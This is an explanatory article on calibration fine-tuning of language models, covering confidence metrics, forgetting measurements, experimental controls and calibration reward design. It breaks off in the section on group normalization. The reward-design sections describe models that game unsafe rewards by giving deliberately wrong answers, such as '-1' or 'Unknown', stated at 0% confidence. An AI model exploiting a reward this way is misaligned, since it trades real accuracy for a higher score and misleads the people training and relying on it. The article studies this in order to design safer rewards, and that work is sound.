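# Calibration fine-tuning and task accuracy: whether teaching a language model to report its confidence makes its answers worse, and whether replay and data mixing prevent it

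## Confidence, calibration and fine-tuning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing one. It can also estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely these estimates match how often the answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to improve this match. Developers who use it also want the model to keep its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly.

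Most models could be better calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven commercial and open models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they got 79% of the answers right. The gap between confidence and accuracy varied widely. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average confidence of 86% and got 36% right. On science trivia, its average confidence was 92% and it got 97% right, so it was slightly underconfident.

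### Two ways to get a confidence

Verbalized confidence is a probability or a level ("high", "low") that the model writes out with its answer. Users can ask for it in the prompt, so it works with any model that accepts prompts, including commercial ones whose internals they can't access. Michael and colleagues found that models often round the probabilities to multiples of 5%, which makes them coarse.

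Token-probability confidence is computed from the probabilities the model assigns to its answer tokens. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher reads off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the answer position and rescales them to sum to one. For a free-text answer of several tokens, the usual score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer does not score low just because it is long.

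Token probability and verbalized confidence can disagree because they measure different things. Token probability measures how likely a particular string is to come next. A model that might write "New York", "NYC" or "New York City" splits its probability among the three, even though all are correct. Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four datasets, held each answer and its verbalized confidence fixed, and changed only the prompt under which they read the token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change alone reversed which kind of confidence looked better.

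Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that in Google's Gemma 3 27B, six measures built from the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in verbalized confidence. The model's internal activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers disturbed the position from which the model generates its answer, the verbalized confidence hardly changed. The network seems to evaluate the answer separately after producing it, and to draw on this evaluation when it verbalizes its confidence.

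So a result about one kind of confidence does not carry over to the other. Even the direction of the gap between them varies. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average verbalized confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same questions. But Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to be higher in the three models where they could compare the two.

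### Four metrics, ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It reports 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right. It reports 60% confidence on the other five and gets two right. Its accuracy is 6 out of 10, or 0.6.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size. A perfect score is zero. If half the answers have an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.4, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so ECE is 0.15.

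The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The four correct answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two correct answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225.

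AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer in 2, and the two tie in 10. Ties count half, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

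Now keep the ten answers and change only the numbers the model writes.

| | Writes 90% or 60% | Writes 80% or 40% instead | Writes 60% every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

A model that always writes its average accuracy has an ECE of zero, since its one group has a confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 60%. It also has no discrimination, because every pair is a tie, so a user learns nothing about which answers to check. The model that writes 80% or 40% is more useful and has a better Brier score, but its ECE is the same. The problem also occurs in practice. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn that ECE can be deceptively low when a model's confidence collapses into a narrow range near its average accuracy.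 A fall in ECE after training is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless AUROC or the Brier score also improves.

### Why train for it

Two models that are each right 90% of the time can differ greatly in usefulness. If one model's confidence drops on the 10% it gets wrong, a person can check those answers, and an automated system can stop or ask for help before acting on them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make this argument in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and add that developers have mostly stopped reporting calibration. They checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

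Calibration can also be improved without training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divides methods into those that rescale the score after the model has produced it and those that change the model. Replacing 90% with 80% and 60% with 40% in the example above is a rescaling. It cannot reduce accuracy because it leaves the answers unchanged.

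But such a rescaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. It also has almost no information to use when a model writes the same number every time, and small models come close to that. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Getting such a model to give a number that separates good answers from bad ones requires changing what it writes.

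### How fine-tuning changes a model

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Pretraining sets them by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text, producing a base model. Fine-tuning then adjusts those weights further.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the standard loss as the sum of the negative log-probabilities of each token in the example given the tokens before it, and training lowers that sum. For calibration, an example might contain a question, an answer and a confidence label, which is the value the model should learn to write. Unless the developer excludes the answer tokens from the loss, the model learns to imitate the answer as well as the confidence label.

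In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying examples, a scoring rule gives each response a reward, and the update makes high-reward responses more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, lists unit tests and exact-match checks as examples. *DéjàQ* (2026) states the usual objective as the expected reward, where each reward is 1 or 0, minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, typically the one training started from. This kind of reward doesn't depend on confidence, so a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence gets the same reward as one stated with 50%. To change that, a developer has to add a confidence reward, a term that scores the stated confidence against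 correctness.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can carry out either kind of training with less compute. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix W and add to it the product BA of two thin matrices, training only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before, and subtracting BA later restores the original. While BA is in place, the model computes with W + BA, so its answers can change even though W has not. These changes can be large. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on work at Thinking Machines Lab, reports that well-configured LoRA matches full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute.

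Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. It can happen because the new examples change weights that the old abilities depend on, and nothing in the new data corrects those changes.

Replay mixes data from earlier training, or a substitute for it, into the new training data. The replay share is the fraction of training tokens or examples that come from replay.

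### What instruction tuning already does

Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant that follows requests, usually through SFT and then reinforcement learning from human preferences. Its tendency to raise accuracy and harm calibration is well documented.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models with their own base versions on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. To keep the effect of training apart from the effect of the chat format, they ran each tuned model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with its chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. They read confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. With the plain prompt the results were these:

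| Model | Accuracy (%), base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 68.8 | 0.066 → 0.118 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 78.6 | 0.057 → 0.080 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 69.8 | 0.043 → 0.240 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 82.1 | 0.040 → 0.113 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 57.0 | 0.062 → 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.4 | 0.103 → 0.223 |

On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, ECE by 13.1 and the Brier score by 6.5 (on the same scale of 100). Using the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. These ECE values are computed from the confidence in all four options, so they are not comparable with values computed from the chosen answer alone.

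In every pair, accuracy rose and calibration worsened, but the ratio between the two changes varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B gained six points of accuracy while its ECE rose by five, and Qwen3 4B gained two while its ECE rose by twenty. If better accuracy required worse calibration, we would expect a more consistent ratio. The developers' training recipes seem a more likely cause, although comparing finished models cannot show which part of a recipe worsened calibration. Müller and colleagues describe the miscalibration: many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on a single answer letter, whatever the question, though Mistral's models were an exception.

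Results for verbalized confidence are mixed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that its calibration also worsened after instruction tuning when they asked each model to rate all four options in turn. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, asked only about the chosen answer, using three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on three benchmarks. ECE from token probabilities rose in all nine cases, but verbalized ECE fell in six of them. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of grade-school science questions, accuracy stayed at 82.2% while average verbalized confidence rose from 49% to 90%, and ECE fell from 33 points to 8.5. The base model had been severely underconfident, so higher confidence across the board reduced its ECE. This does not necessarily mean that the model's confidence became better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

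### One set of weights

Calibration fine-tuning is meant to undo this harm by changing the same network again, and the weights that produce the confidence also produce the answer.

A model's verbalized confidence and its answers may be partly separable. Kumaran and colleagues traced verbalized confidence to a position after the answer, and Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that the direction in a 7-billion-parameter model's activations that tracks verbalized confidence is nearly orthogonal to the direction that tracks actual accuracy. An ideal update would change the first without affecting the second, but ordinary training isn't designed to do this. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) measured where a model's output shifted after training for verbalized confidence. Per token, the shift was strongly concentrated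 at the confidence digits, but the reasoning that leads to the answer is so much longer that it accounted for most of the total KL divergence.

If training a model to report its confidence changes its reasoning, its answers could become better, worse or merely different. The question is whether this training lowers accuracy, on the trained task or on others, and whether replay and the mix of training data can prevent that.

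## What counts as an accuracy cost, and how forgetting is measured

The claim that calibration training "costs accuracy" can mean any of four things:

1. Loss on the trained task: the model gets fewer questions of the trained kind right than it did before training.
2. Loss on other tasks: it gets fewer questions of other kinds right.
3. Forgone gain: it improves on the trained task, but by less than it would have if the developer had trained it for accuracy alone.
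4. Hidden losses: its average holds, but it now fails some questions it used to get right, and new successes make up the difference.

Suppose a developer tests several models on 1,000 questions of the kind used in training and 1,000 four-option questions of other kinds. The numbers below are invented. Methods A, B and C are three ways of training for calibration.

| | Starting model | Accuracy-only training | Method A | Method B | Method C |
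|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained task: right | 600 | 700 | 650 | 700 | 590 |
| Other tasks: right | 700 | 690 | 700 | 640 | 700 |
| Other tasks: right before, wrong after | – | 40 | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Other tasks: wrong before, right after | – | 30 | 100 | 20 | 10 |

Method A gains 50 questions on the trained task, half of what accuracy-only training gained, and loses none overall elsewhere. It also gets 100 questions wrong that the starting model got right. A developer who only compares averages with the starting model would miss both problems. Method B matches accuracy-only training on the trained task but loses 60 questions elsewhere. About 50 of those losses are due to the calibration part, because accuracy-only training also lost 10. Method C does slightly worse on the trained task and barely affects the others.

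A developer who would otherwise leave the model alone should compare the fine-tuned model with the starting model. A developer who will run RLVR anyway, and is deciding whether to add a confidence reward, should compare against RLVR without that reward to see how much accuracy gain is forgone.

### Counting questions

Average accuracy can hide losses that show up only when someone compares the answers one by one. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give a model the same questions before and after a training stage. Forgetting, F, is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong. Backward transfer, BT, is the share that go from wrong to right. Accuracy changes by BT − F, so a steady average shows only that the two are equal. They count this way because pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable. For example,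 remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

On multiple-choice questions, some of these changes are luck. A model that guesses on a four-option question both times has a 3 in 16 chance of being right the first time and wrong the second, although it never knew the answer. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the k options. If its accuracy is a, it gets (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. They multiply this share before training by the error rate after training, and subtract the product:

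F_true = F − [(1 − a_before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − a_after)

For Method A, the starting model gets 0.3/3 = 10% of the other-task questions right by luck, and the trained model gets 30% wrong. Multiplying these rates gives 3%, and subtracting that from the 10% forgetting leaves 7%. If the subtraction gives a negative result, it counts as zero.

The correction can understate forgetting because it treats the guesses before and after training as independent, when a lightly trained model will often repeat its old guess. Method C lost 1% of the questions, which is less than the 3% that the formula subtracts for luck, so its corrected forgetting is zero even if the model did forget those ten answers. The formula overstates forgetting when a model can rule out some of the options, because the model then guesses right more often than the formula assumes. As a check, Harmon and colleagues also counted only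 the questions on which two runs with different random seeds agreed, both before and after training. The two measures were highly correlated.

They applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models, using 18 public benchmarks that they split into about 100 parts. These are some of the corrected totals:

| Training stage | Resulting model | Right → wrong (%) | Wrong → right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
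| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training on a small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning training on a small dataset | LIMO v1 32B | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Large-scale training on code | OpenCodeReasoner 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
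| Large-scale training on mathematics | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5 14B's average accuracy by about one point, but about 17% of its answers changed between right and wrong. On mathematics questions, 6.2% of answers went from right to wrong and 17.8% from wrong to right. In a group of tests labelled "Knowledge/QA", 23.4% went from right to wrong and 5.1% from wrong to right.

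That second figure comes from a small group that includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories, so it does not mean that a quarter of the model's facts disappeared. The base models also saw worked examples in their prompts while the tuned models did not, so some of the changes may come from the prompt. Very small values are hard to tell from noise. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed a model called Intellect-2, yet it still lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%.

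### Right answers that the test misses

When a model loses an answer, it may no longer have the knowledge, or it may still have it but present it in a form that the test doesn't recognize. Counting lost answers doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

Most benchmarks use a short program called a parser to find the answer in the model's output. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code sometimes assigned the right answer to a variable and printed it, so a parser looking for "Answer: B" would miss it. When they had a second language model read the answers instead, the most extreme accuracy losses shrank, but the overall trends stayed the same.

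Calibration training is especially prone to this problem because it often teaches the model to write something new alongside every answer. An experiment on Gemma 3 4B ran into one such format problem.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, show how much missing answer lines can affect measured accuracy. They fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek and asked for the answer on a separate line in a fixed format. Their Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 92.9% to 83.3%, and the share of questions on which it left out the answer line rose from 3% to 18%. Among responses that included the line, accuracy was 96.0% before training and 95.8% after.

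Nearly all of the loss in mathematics seems to come from formatting failures. On commonsense questions, the same restriction reduced the loss only from 6.6 points to 4.0. Leaving out the badly formatted responses can also be misleading, because a model may drop the line mostly on questions that are hard for it.

Asking the same questions in a simpler form is a better check. All twelve fine-tuned versions in this project seemed to have lost commonsense ability, by 3.0 points. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated the questions and allowed only a letter as the reply, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. But the simpler form doesn't suit every task. On logic questions, it pushed even the model without fine-tuning below chance.

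Parsing errors can also give a trained model a false advantage. An early version of their parser took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer. This penalized models that gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, and on one test it gave the fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 points.

### Knowledge that comes back

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at handling the style of text used in the test. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, tested for this by trying to undo the change of style without teaching the model anything new. They trained LLaMA-2 7B and 13B on instruction data for ten epochs (passes through the data), then briefly trained the model from each stage on about 40,000 passages of ordinary web text. To avoid adding knowledge, they chose passages that the original model already predicted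 well, which it had probably seen in pretraining.

After this treatment, models from the early epochs matched or beat the original on two knowledge benchmarks. Models from later epochs improved but still scored below the original. Zhang and colleagues call the first case pseudo forgetting and the second actual forgetting. Actual forgetting began after about four epochs in the 7B model and two in the 13B model. The web text may also have helped in other ways, since some of the restored models beat the original. But if a little familiar text can reverse a loss, the knowledge was probably not erased.

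Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that performance often drops because the first steps of training on a new task disrupt the model's ability to apply what it knows to the old one.

A model sometimes recovers forgotten knowledge without retraining on any old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on one set of invented biographies and then only on new ones. In one setup, its recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly and permanently declined.

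They found that the collapse occurred because the model's internal representations of all the old facts had shifted in the same direction. The shift hid the facts but mostly preserved the differences between them. When the researchers subtracted this shift, the collapse disappeared. The slow decline came from changes specific to each fact, and these did not reverse. A single accuracy measurement cannot distinguish the collapse from the slow decline, so it helps to test at several points during training.

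Whether fine-tuning has erased a model's knowledge or only hidden it, the user doesn't get the right answer. But a better prompt, a better parser or a little extra training may recover hidden knowledge, while a developer has to teach erased knowledge again.

### Abstaining

A model that learns to recognize its uncertainty may start to answer "I don't know". Most benchmarks score that as wrong, so measured accuracy falls even if the model has lost no knowledge.

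Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right. After training, it declines to answer the 20 questions it is least sure about, 6 of which it would have got right. Its accuracy on all 100 questions falls from 70% to 64%, but its accuracy on the 80 it answers is 80%.

A fair report gives both numbers and the share of questions the model attempted, because neither number is enough by itself. The 64% makes the model look less knowledgeable than it is, and the 80% could hide a real loss, since a model can raise its accuracy on attempted questions by attempting only easy ones. A fair report also includes a second test in which the model must answer every question. If accuracy on that test is still 70%, the model has become more cautious without losing accuracy.

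### What the early benchmarks showed

The first large studies of forgetting in language models found substantial losses. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. LLaMA 7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. Adding 10,000 general instruction examples to the training reduced the loss. On the humanities part of MMLU, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 30% with these examples and to 26.8% without them.

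Luo and colleagues also reported that larger models forgot more. Averaged over the five stages, the BLOOMZ model with 1.1 billion parameters lost 9.5% of its initial MMLU score, and the one with 7.1 billion lost 18.4%. The larger model started at 33.1% and the smaller one at 27.2%, or about 11% and 3% after correcting for guessing. Both ended near chance, so each lost almost all of its above-chance accuracy, and the larger model lost more because it started with more. Luo and colleagues also suggest this explanation.

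Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *TRACE*, a benchmark of eight tasks that a model learns one after another, including code completion, arithmetic and classifying statements about monetary policy. They summarize the side effects as the average change in score on six general benchmarks. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the average fell by only 2.6 points, but the score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 26.1% to 3.5%. Gains of about 10 points on multilingual questions and 7 on reading comprehension offset most of the loss in the average.

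The 13B version fell from 43.1% (28.8% according to the paper's abstract) to 2.1% on the same mathematics problems. Replaying 10% of the earlier data, along with some general instruction examples, protected performance on the eight tasks but not on the mathematics problems, where the 7B model scored only 3.0%.

Much of this collapse probably happened because the model stopped reasoning step by step. The training answers for the arithmetic tasks were bare numbers. When Wang and colleagues added reasoning steps to the training examples, the model scored 12.7 points higher on the mathematics problems than after ordinary training on the sequence. A later study by Jiang and colleagues attributed the declines after training on TRACE mainly to a weaker ability to follow instructions.

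Researchers still use TRACE. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), an output on TRACE's classification tasks counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. A right answer with a confidence attached would therefore count as wrong.

Harmon and colleagues found far less forgetting in the training that developers commonly use than early studies had suggested. Forgetting also tended to decrease as models got larger. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 lost 8.5% of the answers at 3 billion parameters and 6.7% at 32 billion. But calibration fine-tuning on a single narrow dataset resembles the early experiments in one important way, so these milder results may not carry over to it.

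### The controls a fair test needs

A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything in the training. To isolate the effect of calibration, researchers need to repeat the training with the same questions, answers, settings and number of steps, but without confidence labels or a confidence reward. This is also the only way to measure any accuracy gain that calibration prevented.

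*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) used the same design to study a different suspected cause. When the training data included facts that were new to the model, accuracy on facts held out from training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When the researchers removed only the new facts, accuracy stayed stable, which is good evidence that learning the new facts caused the fall.

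Another control shuffles the confidence labels among the examples. The model still learns the format and trains on the same mix of values, but the labels no longer indicate which answers are right. If accuracy falls as much as it does with unshuffled labels, the likely cause is the format or the extra training, not learning to judge answers. If expected calibration error (ECE) falls as much with shuffled labels, the model may only have learned to state its average accuracy every time.

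In reinforcement learning, a random reward can also serve as a control. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that rewarding correct answers cut the share of responses with no answer line from 24% to 2.5%, while a random reward had no such effect.

Researchers also need to repeat each training run with several random seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times, changing only the seed, and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. They calculated that, with that much variation, detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 runs of each method.

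Three runs of one model give only a rough estimate of the variation, and part of that variation again came from formatting, since the worst run left out the answer line 41% of the time. Still, a single run that loses two or three points, or none, is weak evidence about whether calibration training did harm.

Finally, the tests should include out-of-domain questions, because training can improve the trained task while harming others. In one experiment, a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning lowered out-of-domain accuracy. Both the models trained without confidence and those trained with shuffled labels should be tested on the same questions, since narrow training can lower out-of-domain accuracy whether or not it involves confidence.

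## Whether accuracy and calibration conflict in principle

Accuracy and calibration are compatible goals, because rescaling a model's confidence leaves its answers unchanged. The harder question is whether a single network trained for both gives worse answers than one trained for accuracy alone.

Three theoretical analyses seem to disagree. One proves that a simple reward favours both accuracy and calibration. Another concludes that training for one goal works against the other, and a third that models above a certain accuracy cannot be perfectly calibrated. The proof is sound but applies more narrowly than it may seem to. The other two analyses rely on assumptions that greatly weaken them, so neither shows that calibration must reduce accuracy.

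### A reward that favours both

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q², and a wrong answer earns −q².

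An obvious worry is that the model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and be perfectly calibrated. Suppose that an answer has a chance p of being right. Its expected reward is

p(2q − q²) + (1 − p)(−q²) = 2pq − q²

For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.16 for one with a 40% chance and 0 for a deliberate error given with 0% confidence.

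Damani and colleagues also worked out which other scores could replace the squared error. Let λ be the reward for a right answer, and let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the penalties for stating confidence q when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The score must be proper, which means that honest confidence gives the lowest expected penalty. It must also satisfy

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

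The reward for a correct answer must be at least as large as any extra penalty for doubting it rather than a wrong answer. For the squared error, this extra penalty is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 is just enough.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The logarithmic score is proper but fails this second test. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. As q approaches zero, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit, so no fixed reward can always offset it. With λ = 1, an answer with a 40% chance of being right, reported at 40% confidence, scores −0.27 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% confidence scores 0.

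*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to any pair of rewards that depend on confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Its two conditions are that honest confidence maximizes the expected reward and that, at a confidence near zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR only just meets the second condition, since both answers earn zero there. The table compares RLCR with four alternatives.

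| Reward | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Expected reward with honest confidence | A deliberate error pays more if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | p | never |
| Squared error only | −(1 − q)² | −q² | −p(1 − p) | anything between 0 and 1 |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 2q − q² | −q² | p² | never |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | p(2p − 1) | below 0.5 |
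| Correctness plus log score | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | below 0.648 |

Damani and colleagues tested the log score on a guessing task. Each example had five options with hidden probabilities. The model saw between zero and five random draws and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was never right, with confidence 0 if it was very unsure. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 examples. With RLCR, it reached an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02. When they replaced the squared error with the log score, it answered −1 almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 even though its ECE and Brier score were both 0, the best possible value.

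This experiment shows that the incentive works, but not that a model would find the escape route unaided, because the prompt pointed it out. When Damani and colleagues used the log score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% with RLCR, so it did not collapse.

Tan and colleagues did see the problem on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed at random, which made some questions much harder. These are the accuracies (%) by difficulty:

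| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The unsafe rewards did the most relative harm on hard questions, where deliberate errors increase the reward most. The log score did more harm than the doubled squared error, as expected from the theory. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero.

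But an incentive to answer wrongly does not always lower accuracy. On another mathematics set, BigMath, the doubled squared error barely affected accuracy, even on hard questions that the model got right only about 32% of the time. Tan and colleagues also reduced the log score's weight to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. At that weight, deliberate errors no longer increased the reward for any confidence above 1/203, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

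Training for calibration alone gives much worse accuracy. Tan and colleagues got accuracies near zero on every dataset when they rewarded only the squared error or only the log score. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for accuracy and trained it further with only the squared-error reward, applied to the whole response. Its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 0% because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0.

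### What the theorem leaves out

The RLCR theorem identifies the best answer and confidence for a single question. It does not show that training will find them, and it does not cover how training affects the model's abilities on other tasks.

The formula has one weakness, although the derivation here is not from Damani and colleagues. At a stated confidence q, a right answer gets a reward of 2q − q² and a wrong one gets −q², so a right answer gets 2q more than a wrong one. That difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.1 at 5%, whereas under a correctness-only reward it is always 1. If the model states 0% confidence, it gets the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so the reward for that response does not push it towards the right answer.

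*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward in another way, which helps explain this. The derivation uses many tests that differ in how heavily they penalize errors. On each test, the model should decline to answer if its confidence is below that test's threshold. Averaging the results over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the RLCR reward, apart from a constant factor. A response with 10% confidence counts as an answer only on the tenth of the tests with the lowest thresholds. On the rest it counts as a refusal, so its correctness doesn't affect the score.

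The same gain in accuracy also earns more reward when the model is already likely to be right. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², so raising p from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925. This would not affect the final result if the model could improve each answer independently, but a network with limited capacity may have to improve some answers at the expense of others. Suppose it can be right half the time on each of two questions, or 90% of the time on one and never on the other. The even split is more accurate, 50% against 45%, but it earns only 0.25 per question, against 0.405 for the uneven one. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares answers to one question at a time.

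The weak incentive to answer correctly at low confidence may already have reduced accuracy in practice. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They point out that the lowest RLCR reward for a right answer equals the highest for a wrong one. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen2.5 3B got 43.1% right when trained with a correctness reward and 22.3% with RLCR. ECE was 0.528 with the correctness reward and 0.091 with RLCR, and the RLCR model's Brier score was also 0.091. The two scores are equal when a model reports only 0% or 100% confidence, so the model had probably moved many of its responses to 0%, where a right answer gets no more reward than a wrong one.

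Reducing the weight of the squared error restores the incentive to answer correctly. With weight k, a right answer gets 1 − k + 2kq more reward than a wrong one, so at k = 1/3 the difference is always at least 2/3. Xuan and colleagues' model answered 44.5% of questions correctly with this weight, and 45.5% with a second reward they designed, which keeps the difference at 1 or more. But the model lost much of the improvement in calibration, with an ECE of 0.307 and 0.303 under these rewards, compared with 0.091 under RLCR. RLCR also did not always reduce accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B got 65.2% on Natural Questions with RLCR and 61.1% without it, although it did worse with RLCR on two other sets of questions.

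### Whether group normalization helps

Some training algorithms rescale rewards in a way that could offset the weak incentive. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common one, samples several responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive rescaled rewards more likely and those with negative ones less likely.

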